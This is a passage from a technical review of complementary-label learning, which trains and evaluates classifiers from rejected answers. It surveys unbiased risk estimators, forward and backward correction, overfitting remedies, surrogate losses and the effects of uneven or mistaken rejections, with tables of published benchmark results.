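In the example above, if the model's scores are the logarithms of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the pairwise sigmoid loss with answer 1 correct is 0.347. The penalty is 0.889 for a rejection of answer 2 and 0.458 for a rejection of answer 3, and their average is 0.674. Doubling that average and subtracting 1 (M₁ − M₂ = 3 − 2) gives 0.347, which equals the original loss.

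Log loss, the standard loss in deep learning, fails the conditions. Its sum over the three answers is 4.27 for the probabilities in the example and 3.30 when all three are equally likely, so M₁ can't be a constant. The symmetric losses that remained are non-convex, which makes them harder to optimise. In 2019, Ishida and colleagues removed the restriction by keeping the sum in the formula instead of requiring it to be constant. The sum varies from item to item, but it depends only on the model's output, so a program can compute it without a label. They note that a 2014 symmetry condition for learning from positive and unlabelled examples likewise turned out to be unnecessary in 2015.

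One advantage of the older losses is that the estimated risk has a lower bound. With a pairwise symmetric loss, that bound is −(K − 1)(K − 2)/2, which is −1 for three answers and −36 for ten. The log-loss version has no lower bound.

The 2017 experiments showed that rejections alone can train a classifier, but that accuracy falls quickly as the number of classes K grows. On MNIST handwritten digits, with 500 examples of each digit divided between training and validation, a linear classifier reached about 95% accuracy with three classes, 87% with five and 57% with ten. Some of this decline would occur with ordinary labels too, since ten digits are harder to tell apart than three. The choice between one-versus-all and pairwise losses, or between sigmoid and ramp losses, made no significant difference.

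Ishida and colleagues also compared their pairwise method with the partial-label method of Cour and colleagues. The two performed similarly on three-class data. On pen-written digits, the pairwise method was more accurate, with 87% against 76% for one group of five digits and 38% against 33% for all ten. The networks had only three hidden units, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the accuracies.

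### Rejections as corrupted labels

The inversion predates complementary labels. *Proper losses for learning from partial labels* (Cid-Sueiro, 2012) relates the true class to the observed label through a matrix of probabilities and uses its pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists even when there are more kinds of observed label than classes. This replaces the unknown correct answer with a *virtual label*, a list of weights for the K ordinary losses.

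With three answers, the ordinary label for answer 1 is (1, 0, 0). The virtual labels for "not 2" and "not 3" are (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), which average to (1, 0, 0). With ten answers, the virtual label has nine ones and a −8. One of Cid-Sueiro's examples contained the three-answer formula seven years before Ishida and colleagues derived it for complementary labels in general in 2019. They acknowledge that their theorem is a special case of a later framework, by Cid-Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez, in *Consistency of Losses for Learning from Weak Labels* (2014). Their own contribution was mainly practical. They made the formula usable for training deep networks on rejections and for choosing among those networks, and showed where it goes wrong.

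*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives the most general statement of the method. It treats a weak label as a clean one that has passed through a known random process, as when an apprentice's diagnosis replaces an expert's. Van Rooyen and Williamson call the process *reconstructible* if some matrix undoes it. They prove that any loss then has a corrected version whose average over weak labels equals the original's average over clean labels. They trace the method to work by Natarajan and colleagues in 2013 on labels that are sometimes wrong, and find it implicit in a 1998 paper by Kearns. In *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Chiang and Sugiyama (2025) fit fifteen kinds of weak supervision into one such scheme and add a second way of rewriting the risk that doesn't use a matrix inverse.

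*Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021) points out that a complementary label is a noisy label that is always wrong. Even so, it is not the worst possible label. Suppose an annotator with three options gives a wrong label with probability p, choosing evenly between the two wrong answers. The corrected loss then has a weight of (2 − p)/(2 − 3p) on the stated answer and −p/(2 − 3p) on each of the others.

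| Share of labels that are wrong | Weight on the stated answer | Weight on each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | −1 |
| 60% | 7 | −3 |
| 67% (guessing) | none exists | none exists |
| 100% (a rejection) | −1 | 1 |

Large weights make the corrected loss noisy. With three classes, an annotator who is wrong two thirds of the time is guessing, and the labels carry no information. An annotator who is reliably wrong gives labels that are easier to learn from than those of one who is right 40% of the time. If the analyst knows how the labels depend on the correct answer, a stronger dependence makes them easier to learn from. If rejections are uneven, or some of them are mistaken, the uniform formula uses the wrong matrix and its guarantee no longer holds. A later section covers those cases.

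This method is also called *backward correction*, a term from Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They contrasted it with *forward correction*, which passes the model's predictions through T and fits them to the observed labels, so T doesn't have to be inverted. Forward correction often did better in their experiments with noisy labels. They explain that the weights in a backward correction can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes optimisation harder. Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro (2025), in *A Unified View of Forward and Backward Losses*, also favour forward losses for their robustness and accuracy. An unbiased risk estimate is therefore not necessarily the best training objective, though it is still useful for evaluation.

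### Choosing settings without correct answers

Practitioners can't use the training loss to choose many training settings, such as the step size, the strength of the penalty on large weights and when to stop. They normally hold back some labelled examples, try several settings and keep the model that scores best on those examples. Without ordinary labels, they can't score models this way. Some applications will never have ordinary labels, such as the surveys on private matters from the first section, which store only an answer that the respondent did not give.

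An unbiased risk estimator solves this by scoring each candidate on held-back rejections. The 2017 experiments set aside a quarter of the rejections and used the zero-one version of the estimator to choose among settings. If accuracy is the only criterion, the best candidate is the one that picks the fewest rejected answers, because the correction doesn't change the ranking.

In 2019, Ishida and colleagues tested whether their estimator could also be used to choose settings for methods with other training objectives. The methods were their own pairwise loss from 2017 and forward correction, which Yu and colleagues had applied to complementary labels in 2018. They used 90% of the rejections for training and 10% for validation, trained for 250 passes over the data at each of six learning rates, and kept the model with the best validation score from any pass. They computed this score on the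 validation rejections, using either the method's own objective or the unbiased estimator. The datasets, each with ten classes, were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), cursive Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over four trials, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Data | Pairwise, own score | Pairwise, unbiased score | Forward, own score | Forward, unbiased score |
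|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.3 (3.3) | 80.2 (2.9) | 88.7 (0.3) | 89.4 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.7 (1.6) | 75.7 (1.2) | 77.5 (1.2) | 73.5 (5.5) |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 56.7 (4.9) | 56.1 (4.2) | 62.0 (1.1) | 65.4 (1.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.4 (2.0) | 25.9 (7.6) | 30.8 (1.6) | 30.8 (1.7) |

Ishida and colleagues conclude that the unbiased score does as well or better in most cases. This is fair, since in eight comparisons it was ahead in four, level in one and slightly behind in another. But it lost the other two by 4.0 and 7.5 points, the largest differences in the set, and it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points overall. Both large losses came with a wide spread between trials, which suggests that the score sometimes selected a poor model.

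Noise could explain this. The validation set for CIFAR-10 had 5,000 rejections. By the variance formula in the previous section, the accuracy estimate for a ten-class model that is about 30% accurate has a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 0.65 for 5,000 ordinary labels. Each search chose among 1,500 candidates (six learning rates times 250 passes), so it could easily have picked a model whose estimate was too high by chance. Models from neighbouring passes agree on most items, so their estimates share most of the same error, but the estimates for models trained at very different learning rates may not.

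The results also weaken one argument for the estimator. Ishida and colleagues write that forward correction needs correct answers for validation, because its objective doesn't measure the error rate. Yet in their experiment they chose forward-corrected models by that objective, using only rejections, and did about as well. A practitioner who only wants to rank models from one method may therefore not need the unbiased estimator. The estimator is more useful for comparing methods that train on different objectives, or for finding out whether the best model is accurate enough to use. Checking that model's accuracy requires a fresh set of rejections, because its score on the validation set is partly luck.

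### Ordinary labels and rejections in one objective

The random-option procedure produces confirmations as well as rejections, and so far the training objective has used only the rejections. Since both kinds of data give an unbiased estimate of the same risk, a weighted average of the two is also unbiased. Ishida and colleagues proposed this objective in 2017:

α × (average ordinary loss on the ordinary labels) + (1 − α) × (average corrected loss on the rejections),

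where α is any fixed number between 0 and 1.

To test it, they split each training set to give K − 1 rejections for every ordinary label, the ratio that random questions produce, and set α to 1/2. The mixture had the highest average accuracy on all 24 tasks. The table shows the accuracies for five of these tasks, in per cent, averaged over ten trials.

| Task | K | Ordinary labels only | Rejections only | Both |
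|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms, first version | 3 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 86.9 |
| Pen-written digits, one group of five | 5 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| Pen-written digits, all | 10 | 61.7 | 41.1 | 66.9 |
| Postal digits (USPS), all | 10 | 43.7 | 28.5 | 59.3 |
| Letters | 25 | 11.9 | 6.5 | 31.0 |

Rejections alone beat ordinary labels only on the waveform task in the first row, even though there were K − 1 times as many rejections. This agrees with the finding for measurement, where K − 1 rejections match an ordinary label only for a model that is always right. More surprisingly, the two kinds of label together reached 31% on letters, though neither did much better than chance (4%) on its own. There were only 22 ordinary labels per letter, including those set aside for validation, so a modest amount of extra information could have made a large difference.

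Ishida and colleagues chose a weight of 1/2 for simplicity and tried no other, so the experiment doesn't show that it is a good choice. Two other rules give very different weights. The first applies the ordinary loss to every confirmation and the corrected loss to every rejection, then averages over all items. This weights each kind of data by its share of the total, as van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) do in their bound for data of mixed quality in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*. For the letters, it would give the ordinary labels a weight of 0.04. The second rule minimises the variance of the accuracy estimate, as in the previous section, and would give them 0.89 for a model at 12% accuracy. The best weight for measuring a model may not be the best for training one, but the gap is wide enough that the choice is worth testing.

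A yes-or-no question about one of K answers has 2K possible outcomes, from "yes, 1" to "no, K", but only K possible correct answers. The transition matrix therefore has more rows than columns, so many different matrices can serve as its inverse, and each value of α corresponds to one of them. They all give the same average loss but with different variances. *On the selection of loss functions under known weak label models* found that the choice of inverse, together with the choice of ordinary loss, strongly affects how well the trained model performs.

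Weighting by share helps when the kind of label each item receives was not randomised. Suppose a hospital has confirmed diagnoses mostly for easy cases and rejections mostly for hard ones. With α = 1/2, the objective gives each group half the weight whatever its size, so the easy cases may count for too much. Weighting by share avoids this because the corrected loss on a rejection averages to the ordinary loss for that item's correct answer, and each item counts once whichever kind of label it has. Cid-Sueiro had shown, for three possible answers, that the loss stays valid even if some classes receive ordinary labels more often than others. The rejections must still be uniform over the wrong answers.

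When the data come from random questions, every value of α targets the same risk, and a practitioner can tune α on held-out data. The held-out data can include confirmations as well as rejections, which makes the validation score less noisy than the one in the 2019 comparison.

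## Why unbiased training overfits and which losses work better

The corrected log loss can be negative on a single item, as the previous section showed, but its average over the whole population equals the ordinary risk and so is never negative. During training, however, the average over the training set falls below zero, and accuracy on new items then drops. Ishida and colleagues reported this in 2019 on the MNIST digits, with one uniformly drawn rejection per image. A linear model's training risk fell below zero after about 100 passes over the data (*epochs*), and its test accuracy peaked at about the same time and then slowly declined. A network with one hidden layer of 500 units fell below zero much sooner and lost much more accuracy.

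A negative risk estimate is a warning sign here. No classifier has a true risk below zero, so the estimate must be wrong for the classifier that training has found. The negative value does no harm in itself, since subtracting a constant from any loss can make it negative without changing what the model learns.

### One fixed rejection per item

In the earlier example with three answers, the first is correct. Suppose the supervisor rejected answer 3, and a flexible network memorises this by giving answer 3 a probability of 0.001 and splitting the rest evenly between the other two. The corrected loss is then −5.52. If the supervisor had rejected answer 2 instead, the same output would have a loss of 6.91. The average of the two is 0.69, which is the ordinary log loss of a model that splits its probability evenly between the correct answer and one other. The corrected loss is guaranteed to be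 unbiased only on average over the possible rejections, but the training set contains just one of them. Training therefore pushes the loss towards −5.52 without the 6.91 that should offset it.

The even split arises because, for any given probability on the rejected answer, the corrected loss is lowest when the other K − 1 answers share the rest equally. A network that fits every rejection perfectly therefore learns nothing about which of the remaining answers is right. A simple model can't fit the rejections this closely, because it has to give similar items similar predictions even when their rejected answers differ.

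Chou, Niu and colleagues tested this explanation in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) by changing only the labels. They trained the same models on ordinary labels, on one fixed rejection per image, and on rejections redrawn for every image in every epoch. The models were a linear classifier and a small network on MNIST, and two deep networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With fixed rejections, the training risk fell far below zero, and the problem was worse with more flexible models. With redrawn rejections, the same corrected loss fluctuated widely but did not stay negative.

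Redrawing helps diagnose the problem but can't be used to fix it, because drawing a new wrong answer requires knowing the right one. It also gives the model far more information than a single rejection per item. With ten possible answers, an image takes about 25 epochs on average to receive all nine possible rejections. The experiment therefore shows that the formula works when each item eventually gets all its rejections, but it doesn't show how much a better loss could learn from just one.

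### Measuring and training with the same estimator

This failure doesn't undermine the accuracy estimates of Yin and colleagues, which use the same risk rewrite to measure a model rather than train one. A model being measured is fixed before the rejections arrive, so items that make it look better than it is tend to cancel those that make it look worse. In training, the rejections are fixed and the optimiser searches for a model that scores well on them, which favours models whose scores overstate how good they are.

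Overfitting can be extreme even without a neural network. For 900 four-option questions with one rejection each, a lookup table could store a random option other than the rejected one for each question. The table avoids all 900 rejections, so the estimator gives an accuracy of 3 × 1 − 2, or 100%. Its true accuracy is about 33%. If supervisors then make a new, independent rejection on each question, they will reject about 200 of the table's answers, and the estimate will drop to the correct 33%.

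How much this matters depends on how freely training can adapt the model to the data. Chou and colleagues note that estimates that are good for fixed models can remain good during training when the model is simple, but may not when it is complex. It is sensible to train on a more stable loss and hold out some rejections to measure the result. Ye, Mai and colleagues (2024) provide the unbiased estimator for this purpose in *libcll*, a software toolkit for complementary labels, though they are unsure how reliable such validation is.

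### Clipping and gradient ascent

The first remedies kept the unbiased estimator and stopped it from going negative. Ishida and colleagues split the estimated risk into K terms, one for each possible correct answer. With n items in total, the term for answer k is

r_k = (1/n) × [sum of L_k over all items − (K − 1) × sum of L_k over items where k was rejected].

Only the items whose correct answer is k should contribute to this term, but the first sum includes every item. About one in K − 1 of the other items has k as its rejected answer, so multiplying the second sum by K − 1 estimates how much to subtract. A model that has memorised the rejections has a very large L_k on the items in the second sum, so the formula subtracts too much.

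*Clipping* replaces each r_k with max(0, r_k) before adding them up. Kiryo and colleagues had used this idea in 2017 to learn from positive and unlabelled examples. Clipping stops a negative term from influencing the model, but it doesn't undo the memorising that made the term negative.

*Gradient ascent* tries to undo it. For each small batch of training items, the program

1. calculates the K terms;
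2. takes an ordinary training step if every term is above a threshold −β;
3. otherwise takes only the terms below the threshold and adjusts the model to raise them, with the step size multiplied by a factor γ.

Ishida and colleagues set β to 0 and γ to 1. The correction made little difference to linear models, but with flexible models, gradient ascent gave the best test accuracy for most of training, followed by clipping and then the uncorrected estimator.

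Wang and colleagues recommend a similar correction, which takes the absolute value of any term that could go negative. Reducing the absolute value of a negative term raises the term, much as gradient ascent does. For a related problem with two classes, they prove that the correction adds a bias that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, because a term with a positive true value rarely comes out negative in a large sample. But this proof assumes a classifier chosen independently of the data, and training pushes the terms down. Their bound for the trained classifier adds a penalty for the model's flexibility, which can be large for a deep network on a realistic amount of data.

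### Rewriting the error before smoothing it

The aim is a low error rate, which is the risk under zero-one loss. Training on rejections requires rewriting that risk in terms of rejections and replacing zero-one loss with a smooth loss. The unbiased method replaces the loss first, using log loss, and then rewrites the risk. This gives −(K − 1)L_k + Σ_j L_j, whose first term has no lower limit. Chou and colleagues removed the negative term by rewriting the risk first and then replacing the loss.

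The same rewrite is harmless if it comes first. As the previous section showed, the corrected zero-one loss is K − 1 when the model picks the rejected answer and 0 otherwise, so it can't be negative on any sample. The remaining step is to replace "the model picks the rejected answer" with something smooth that grows with p̄, the probability the model gives to that answer. The result is a *surrogate complementary loss*. Two examples are

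−ln(1 − p̄) and exp(p̄).

Both losses reach their minimum when p̄ is zero, so further training on the item cannot lower them, whereas the unbiased loss can keep falling without limit. Neither loss favours an even split of probability among the remaining answers, so rejections on similar items can determine which of those answers becomes most probable.

The table shows how one training step moves each score in the previous section's example, where the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The last column gives the cosine similarity to the ordinary step, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

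| Label and loss | Answer 1 (correct) | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label, log loss | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1 |
| "Not 2", unbiased | +0.3 | −1.2 | +0.9 | 0.42 |
| "Not 3", unbiased | +0.3 | +0.8 | −1.1 | 0.08 |
| "Not 2", −ln(1 − p̄) | +0.175 | −0.2 | +0.025 | 0.90 |
| "Not 3", −ln(1 − p̄) | +0.078 | +0.022 | −0.1 | 0.60 |

The surrogate loss raises the other scores in proportion to the model's current probabilities. This helps here because the model already favours the correct answer. If it favoured answer 2, a rejection of answer 3 would strengthen that mistake until someone rejected answer 2 on this item or a similar one.

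The surrogate steps are biased, since their average is less than half the size of the ordinary step, but the final result need not be biased. Under the uniform assumption, the supervisor rejects answer k with probability (1 − η_k)/(K − 1), where η_k is the probability that k is correct. With unlimited data, the model that minimises −ln(1 − p̄) then gives every answer its true probability. Under the same assumption, this loss differs from the forward-correction loss only by the constant ln(K − 1), so the two should train identical models.

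### Does a better gradient explain the improvement?

Chou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. To check this, they trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels and, during training, calculated the gradient that a single rejection per image would have given. The mean squared error was about 0.05 for the unbiased estimator and 0.0002 for −ln(1 − p̄). Almost all of the unbiased estimator's error came from variance, while almost all of the error for −ln(1 − p̄) came from bias.

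Part of this 250-fold difference arises because the surrogate loss produces smaller steps. In the three-answer example, the squared error averages 2.0 for the unbiased loss and 0.065 for the surrogate, but a model that didn't move would have an error of 0.14. The direction of the gradient is better evidence, because step size doesn't affect it. Chou and colleagues found that the unbiased gradient pointed in the right direction when they averaged it over all possible rejections, but not when they used one rejection per image. With one rejection, the exponential surrogate's gradient was closer to the right direction than the unbiased one.

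Gradient error still can't be the whole explanation. Gradient ascent had a mean squared error of about 31, roughly 600 times that of the uncorrected estimator, but it trained a more accurate classifier. These measurements were taken while training a model on ordinary labels, so they may not describe the gradients each method produces during its own training.

### Accuracy in practice

The 2020 paper compared the methods on the same benchmarks, each with ten classes and one uniform rejection per image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for five of the eight combinations of data and model.

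| Data and model | Unbiased | Clipping | Gradient ascent | Forward correction | −ln(1 − p̄) | exp(p̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 85.0 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| MNIST, small network | 80.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 92.5 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, small network | 54.3 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.9 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 50.6 | 47.1 | 49.2 |
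| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 29.1 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet trained with the unbiased estimator did barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 31% with clipping, 37% with gradient ascent, and between 47% and 51% with the surrogate losses.

The results in the table also depend heavily on details of training. Forward correction and −ln(1 − p̄) are the same loss up to a constant, but they differ by 12 points on Kuzushiji-MNIST. Chance, the choice of learning rate or numerical details must account for that gap, so the ranking among the surrogate losses means little. A year earlier, Ishida and colleagues had found the opposite order in a validation experiment with a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where gradient ascent reached 36.8% and forward correction 30.8%.

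In 2024, Ye and colleagues reran the methods under the same conditions, with random flips and crops of the training photographs. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.5% for −ln(1 − p̄), 61.2% for the exponential loss, 58.0% for gradient ascent and 46.8% for clipping. These results support the 2020 order. With a small network on simpler images, gradient ascent was about as accurate as −ln(1 − p̄) on MNIST (94.4% against 94.2%) and more accurate on Kuzushiji-MNIST (74.3% against 71.9%). The evidence for surrogate losses is therefore strongest for large networks on harder images.

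### Learning from the images as well as the rejections

More recent methods gain accuracy mainly by making better use of the images. *Complementary Label Learning with Positive Label Guessing and Negative Label Enhancement* (Li, Li and Jia, 2025) compares several of them, again with one rejection per image. POCR trains the network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. SELF-CL adds self-supervised learning, in which the images provide the training signal, and also trains the network on its own outputs. ComCo uses contrastive learning, which moves the internal representations of related images together and those of unrelated images apart. The last row shows PLNL, the paper's own method.

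| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic surrogate loss | 79.9 | 30.7 |
| SELF-CL | 89.0 | 30.9 |
| ComCo | 89.4 | 32.4 |
| POCR | 94.2 | 35.0 |
| PLNL | 94.8 | 55.3 |

PLNL first trains for 20 epochs with the surrogate loss. It then compares the network's predictions for a lightly altered and a heavily altered version of each image. If the top answer in both versions has stayed the same for several epochs, was never the rejected one, and has a high enough probability, PLNL treats it as correct. For each remaining image, it finds the images with the most similar outputs, counts which answers supervisors rejected for them, and adds the most frequent ones to the remaining image's own rejections. This automates the reasoning in the first section's hospital example.

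On CIFAR-10, PLNL eventually assigned a guessed answer to 93% of the images, and 97% of those answers were correct. Removing the guessed answers lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points on STL-10, while removing the rejections borrowed from neighbours lowered it by only 0.5 and 2 points.

These methods need a way to alter an item without changing its correct answer. Flipping or cropping a photograph usually works, but there is no obvious equivalent for a patient's record. The training procedure matters as much as the loss. The logarithmic surrogate reached 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet in 2020, 65% in the 2024 toolkit and 80% in the runs by Li and colleagues. This gain is larger than the gain from replacing clipping with a surrogate loss in the 2020 table.

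Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to make the risk estimate itself stable. In *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, they group items by their rejected answer and calculate the average loss a perfect classifier would have in each group. With three equally common answers, half the items in the "not 3" group belong to answer 1, so a perfect classifier's zero-one loss against answer 1 averages 0.5 there. Training uses these averages as targets and penalises deviation in either direction, so the model gains nothing by pushing a loss below its target. They prove that the excess risk shrinks as the groups grow, and that misestimating how common each answer is adds only a proportionate error. On MNIST with one rejection per image, however, the method scored 92.3% against 93.4% for a simpler complementary loss, and they report no significant overall advantage.

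None of the basic losses does well when there are many possible answers. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with one uniform rejection per image. Forward correction reached 5.5% accuracy, clipping 1.4%, and gradient ascent 1.0%, the same as guessing. The rejections contain too little information. By the formula in the first section, 50,000 of them convey at most about 725 bits, as much as 109 ordinary labels, or roughly one per class. On CIFAR-10, the same number of rejections can convey as much as 2,300 ordinary labels. Learning from the images might help, but Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 only with several rejections per image.

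## When rejections are uneven or mistaken

The accuracy estimate and most of the training losses described so far assume that supervisors never reject the correct answer and reject every wrong answer equally often. Real supervisors don't reliably meet either assumption. Violations of the two assumptions shift the accuracy estimate in opposite directions, and even small violations of either can shift it by a lot.

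### What each fault does to the accuracy estimate

Suppose a share e of the rejections hit the correct answer. Suppose also that these mistakes are as common on items the model gets right as on the others, and that the remaining rejections fall evenly on the wrong answers. A model with accuracy A then picks the rejected answer with probability

A × e + (1 − A) × (1 − e)/(K − 1).

The estimator multiplies this by K − 1 and subtracts the result from 1. On average it gives

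Â = A + e(1 − KA).

With ten options, a true accuracy of 0.9 and 2% of rejections mistaken, the estimated accuracy is 0.74. Out of 1,000 rejections, 20 are mistaken, and the model answered 18 of those items correctly. The estimator treats each of these 18 answers as an exposed error and counts it as nine errors, which lowers the estimated number of correct answers by 162. The other two mistaken rejections raise it by about 2.

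Supervisors probably make more mistakes on hard items, where the model is also less accurate. In that case, the second A in the formula should be replaced by the model's accuracy on the wrongly rejected items. If the model gets only half of those items right, the estimate in the example is 0.82, still 8 points too low.

Uneven rejection usually has the opposite effect. Let r be the probability that the supervisor rejects the model's answer when that answer is wrong. The estimator assumes that r is 1/(K − 1). For any other r, and with no mistaken rejections, it gives on average

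Â = 1 − (K − 1) × r × (1 − A).

With four options, an accuracy of 0.6 and r = 0.1, the model makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions, and the supervisor exposes 40 of them instead of the expected 133. The estimator multiplies 40 by three to get 120 errors, which gives an accuracy of 0.88.

A low r is likely whenever supervisors choose what to reject, because they tend to pick the most obviously wrong option, which a competent model seldom gives. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of handwritten digits. An annotator looking at a 3 is more likely to say "not 1" than "not 8", because a 1 looks less like a 3. A classifier that misreads the 3 is more likely to call it an 8 than a 1. Asking raters for the most tempting wrong answer can cause the reverse error. With r = 0.5, the same model would score 0.40.

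Mistaken rejections that occur at random preserve the ranking of models as long as e is below 1/K, because the first formula can be written as e + (1 − Ke)A, which then rises with A. Uneven rejections can reverse the ranking because r depends on which mistakes a model makes. For example, a model with 70% accuracy and random errors scores 0.70, while the model with 60% accuracy scores 0.88.

When rejections are both uneven and mistaken, the average estimate is 1 − (K − 1)[Ae + (1 − A)r]. The rejections give only one number, the share that hit the model's answer, which is not enough to determine the three unknowns A, e and r. The two faults can also cancel, so a plausible estimate is no evidence that the assumptions hold.

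The random assignment of experts that Yin and colleagues propose fixes r at 1/(K − 1) for every item, whatever mistakes the model makes. It also makes mistaken rejections rarer, but can't prevent them. A specialist can wrongly reject only a case from their own field, and on average only one question in K goes to a specialist in the right field. With ten options, specialists would have to reject about 18% of the cases in their own fields for 2% of all rejections to be mistaken.

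If e is known, an analyst can correct for it with A = (Â − e)/(1 − Ke). Estimating e requires many items with known correct answers, because in the ten-option example an error of one point in e shifts the corrected accuracy by ten points. Reaching a given precision this way takes about 22 times as many known answers as using them to measure the model's accuracy directly. Estimating e is therefore worthwhile only if the same supervisors will judge many models.

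### Correcting for a known pattern

The transition matrix T can describe both faults, with mistaken rejections on its diagonal and uneven ones off it. If T is known and has an inverse, the risk rewrite still gives an unbiased estimate. The accuracy estimate is the average of the items' scores, where each score is the entry of T⁻¹ in the row of the model's answer and the column of the rejected answer. In the uniform case these entries are 1 and −(K − 2), which gives the original estimator again.

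Correcting for uneven rejections makes the estimate noisier. Suppose there are three answers, of which 1 and 2 look alike. When either is correct, supervisors reject 3 nine times out of ten and the wrong lookalike once. When 3 is correct, they reject 1 and 2 equally often. A model that answers 1 then scores 0.56 if the supervisor rejects 3, 5 if they reject 2, and −5 if they reject 1. These scores average to 1 when the correct answer is 1 and to 0 when it is 2. Only the rare rejections distinguish 1 from 2, so the estimate depends heavily on a small part of the data.

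Forward correction, as Yu and colleagues apply it, avoids inverting T. For each item, the program

1. computes the model's probability p_j for every answer j;
2. converts these into predicted rejection probabilities, q_k = Σ_j T_kj p_j;
3. charges the loss −ln q_k, where k is the answer the supervisor rejected.

After training, the program drops the second step and takes the answer with the highest p_j.

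With the three answers above and model probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted rejection probabilities are 0.07, 0.12 and 0.81. If the supervisor rejects answer 2, training lowers the score of answer 1 and raises the score of answer 3, because the supervisor is five times as likely to reject 2 when 3 is correct as when 1 is. Under the uniform assumption, training would instead raise the score of answer 1 the most.

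Yu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, forward correction finds the same classifier as training on ordinary labels. The proof assumes that T is known and invertible, that rejections depend only on the correct answer, and that the loss is minimized by predicting the true probabilities, as log loss and squared error are. The theorem doesn't make the training loss an estimate of the classifier's error rate.

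They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of simulated rejections. In the first, all nine wrong answers were equally likely to be rejected. In the second, the nine fell into three groups that received 60%, 30% and 10% of the rejections. In the third, supervisors rejected only three of the nine, a different three for each class. Ordinary labels gave 90.8% accuracy.

| Method | Uniform | Nine answers, uneven | Three answers only |
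|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss, which assumes uniformity | 41.2 | 43.0 | 18.1 |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 73.4 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 43.0 | 70.6 | 84.6 |

Uneven rejections thus help a method that accounts for the unevenness, though they harm one that ignores it. If supervisors say "not 4" only when the correct answer is one of a few classes, that rejection narrows down the answer much more than a uniform one would. A later section discusses restricting the supervisor's options on purpose for this reason.

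### Estimating the matrix

The last row of the table depends on *anchor points*, items whose correct answer is beyond doubt. Yu and colleagues assume that someone can label five or ten of them per class. They train a network to predict which answer supervisors will reject, then average its predictions over the anchor points of class j. This average estimates column j of T, because that column contains the true rejection probabilities for an item that certainly belongs to class j.

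Counting rejections directly on so few anchor points would not work, because fifty items contain only about two mistaken rejections if the rate is 4%, and each column has ten entries to estimate. The network helps by pooling information from the whole training set, but only if its predictions are right. On uniform rejections they were not, and accuracy fell from 73% to 43%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's poor estimate of the rejection probabilities.

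Anchor points are also easy items by definition. If supervisors behave differently on hard items, a matrix estimated from anchor points will be inaccurate for those items.

### Predicting the rejection first

*Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates* (Lin and Lin, 2022) separates two steps that forward correction combines. The first step trains any model that outputs probabilities to predict which answer the supervisor will reject. The second step classifies a new item by comparing the predicted rejection probabilities with each column of T and choosing the answer whose column is closest, measured by the sum of absolute differences. Because the first step is an ordinary prediction task, it works with nearest neighbours or decision trees as well as neural networks.

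Their theorem bounds the error rate by

(4√2/γ) × √D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between probability distributions) between the predicted rejections and the correct column of T, and γ is the smallest distance between two columns. The columns must differ, but T needs no inverse. In exchange, the result is informative only if every item has one definite answer that a good enough model could find, since otherwise D can't approach zero. This offers a way out of the earlier three-answer example in which T has no inverse, because the column for answer 1 is the average of the other two. If each item has a definite answer, an item that draws rejections of both 2 and 3 must belong to answer 1.

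The theorem also covers cases where the assumed matrix is wrong. If no column of the true matrix differs from the assumed one by more than ε, the bound grows by 2ε/γ. If rejections are assumed to be uniform and truthful but a share e are mistaken, the bound grows by 2(K − 1)e, or 36 percentage points with ten answers and e = 0.02. This is a worst case. Supervisors still reject the correct answer least often as long as e is below 1/K, so the mistakes would cause no extra errors if the rejection probabilities were known perfectly.

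In experiments on the MNIST digits, Lin and Lin split each class's nine wrong answers into three groups that received 75%, 24% and 1% of the rejections. Accuracy with the logarithmic surrogate loss from the previous section, which assumes uniform rejections, fell from 94% to 28%. Forward correction with the true matrix and Lin and Lin's own method both reached 95%. Milder unevenness had little effect on any method's accuracy.

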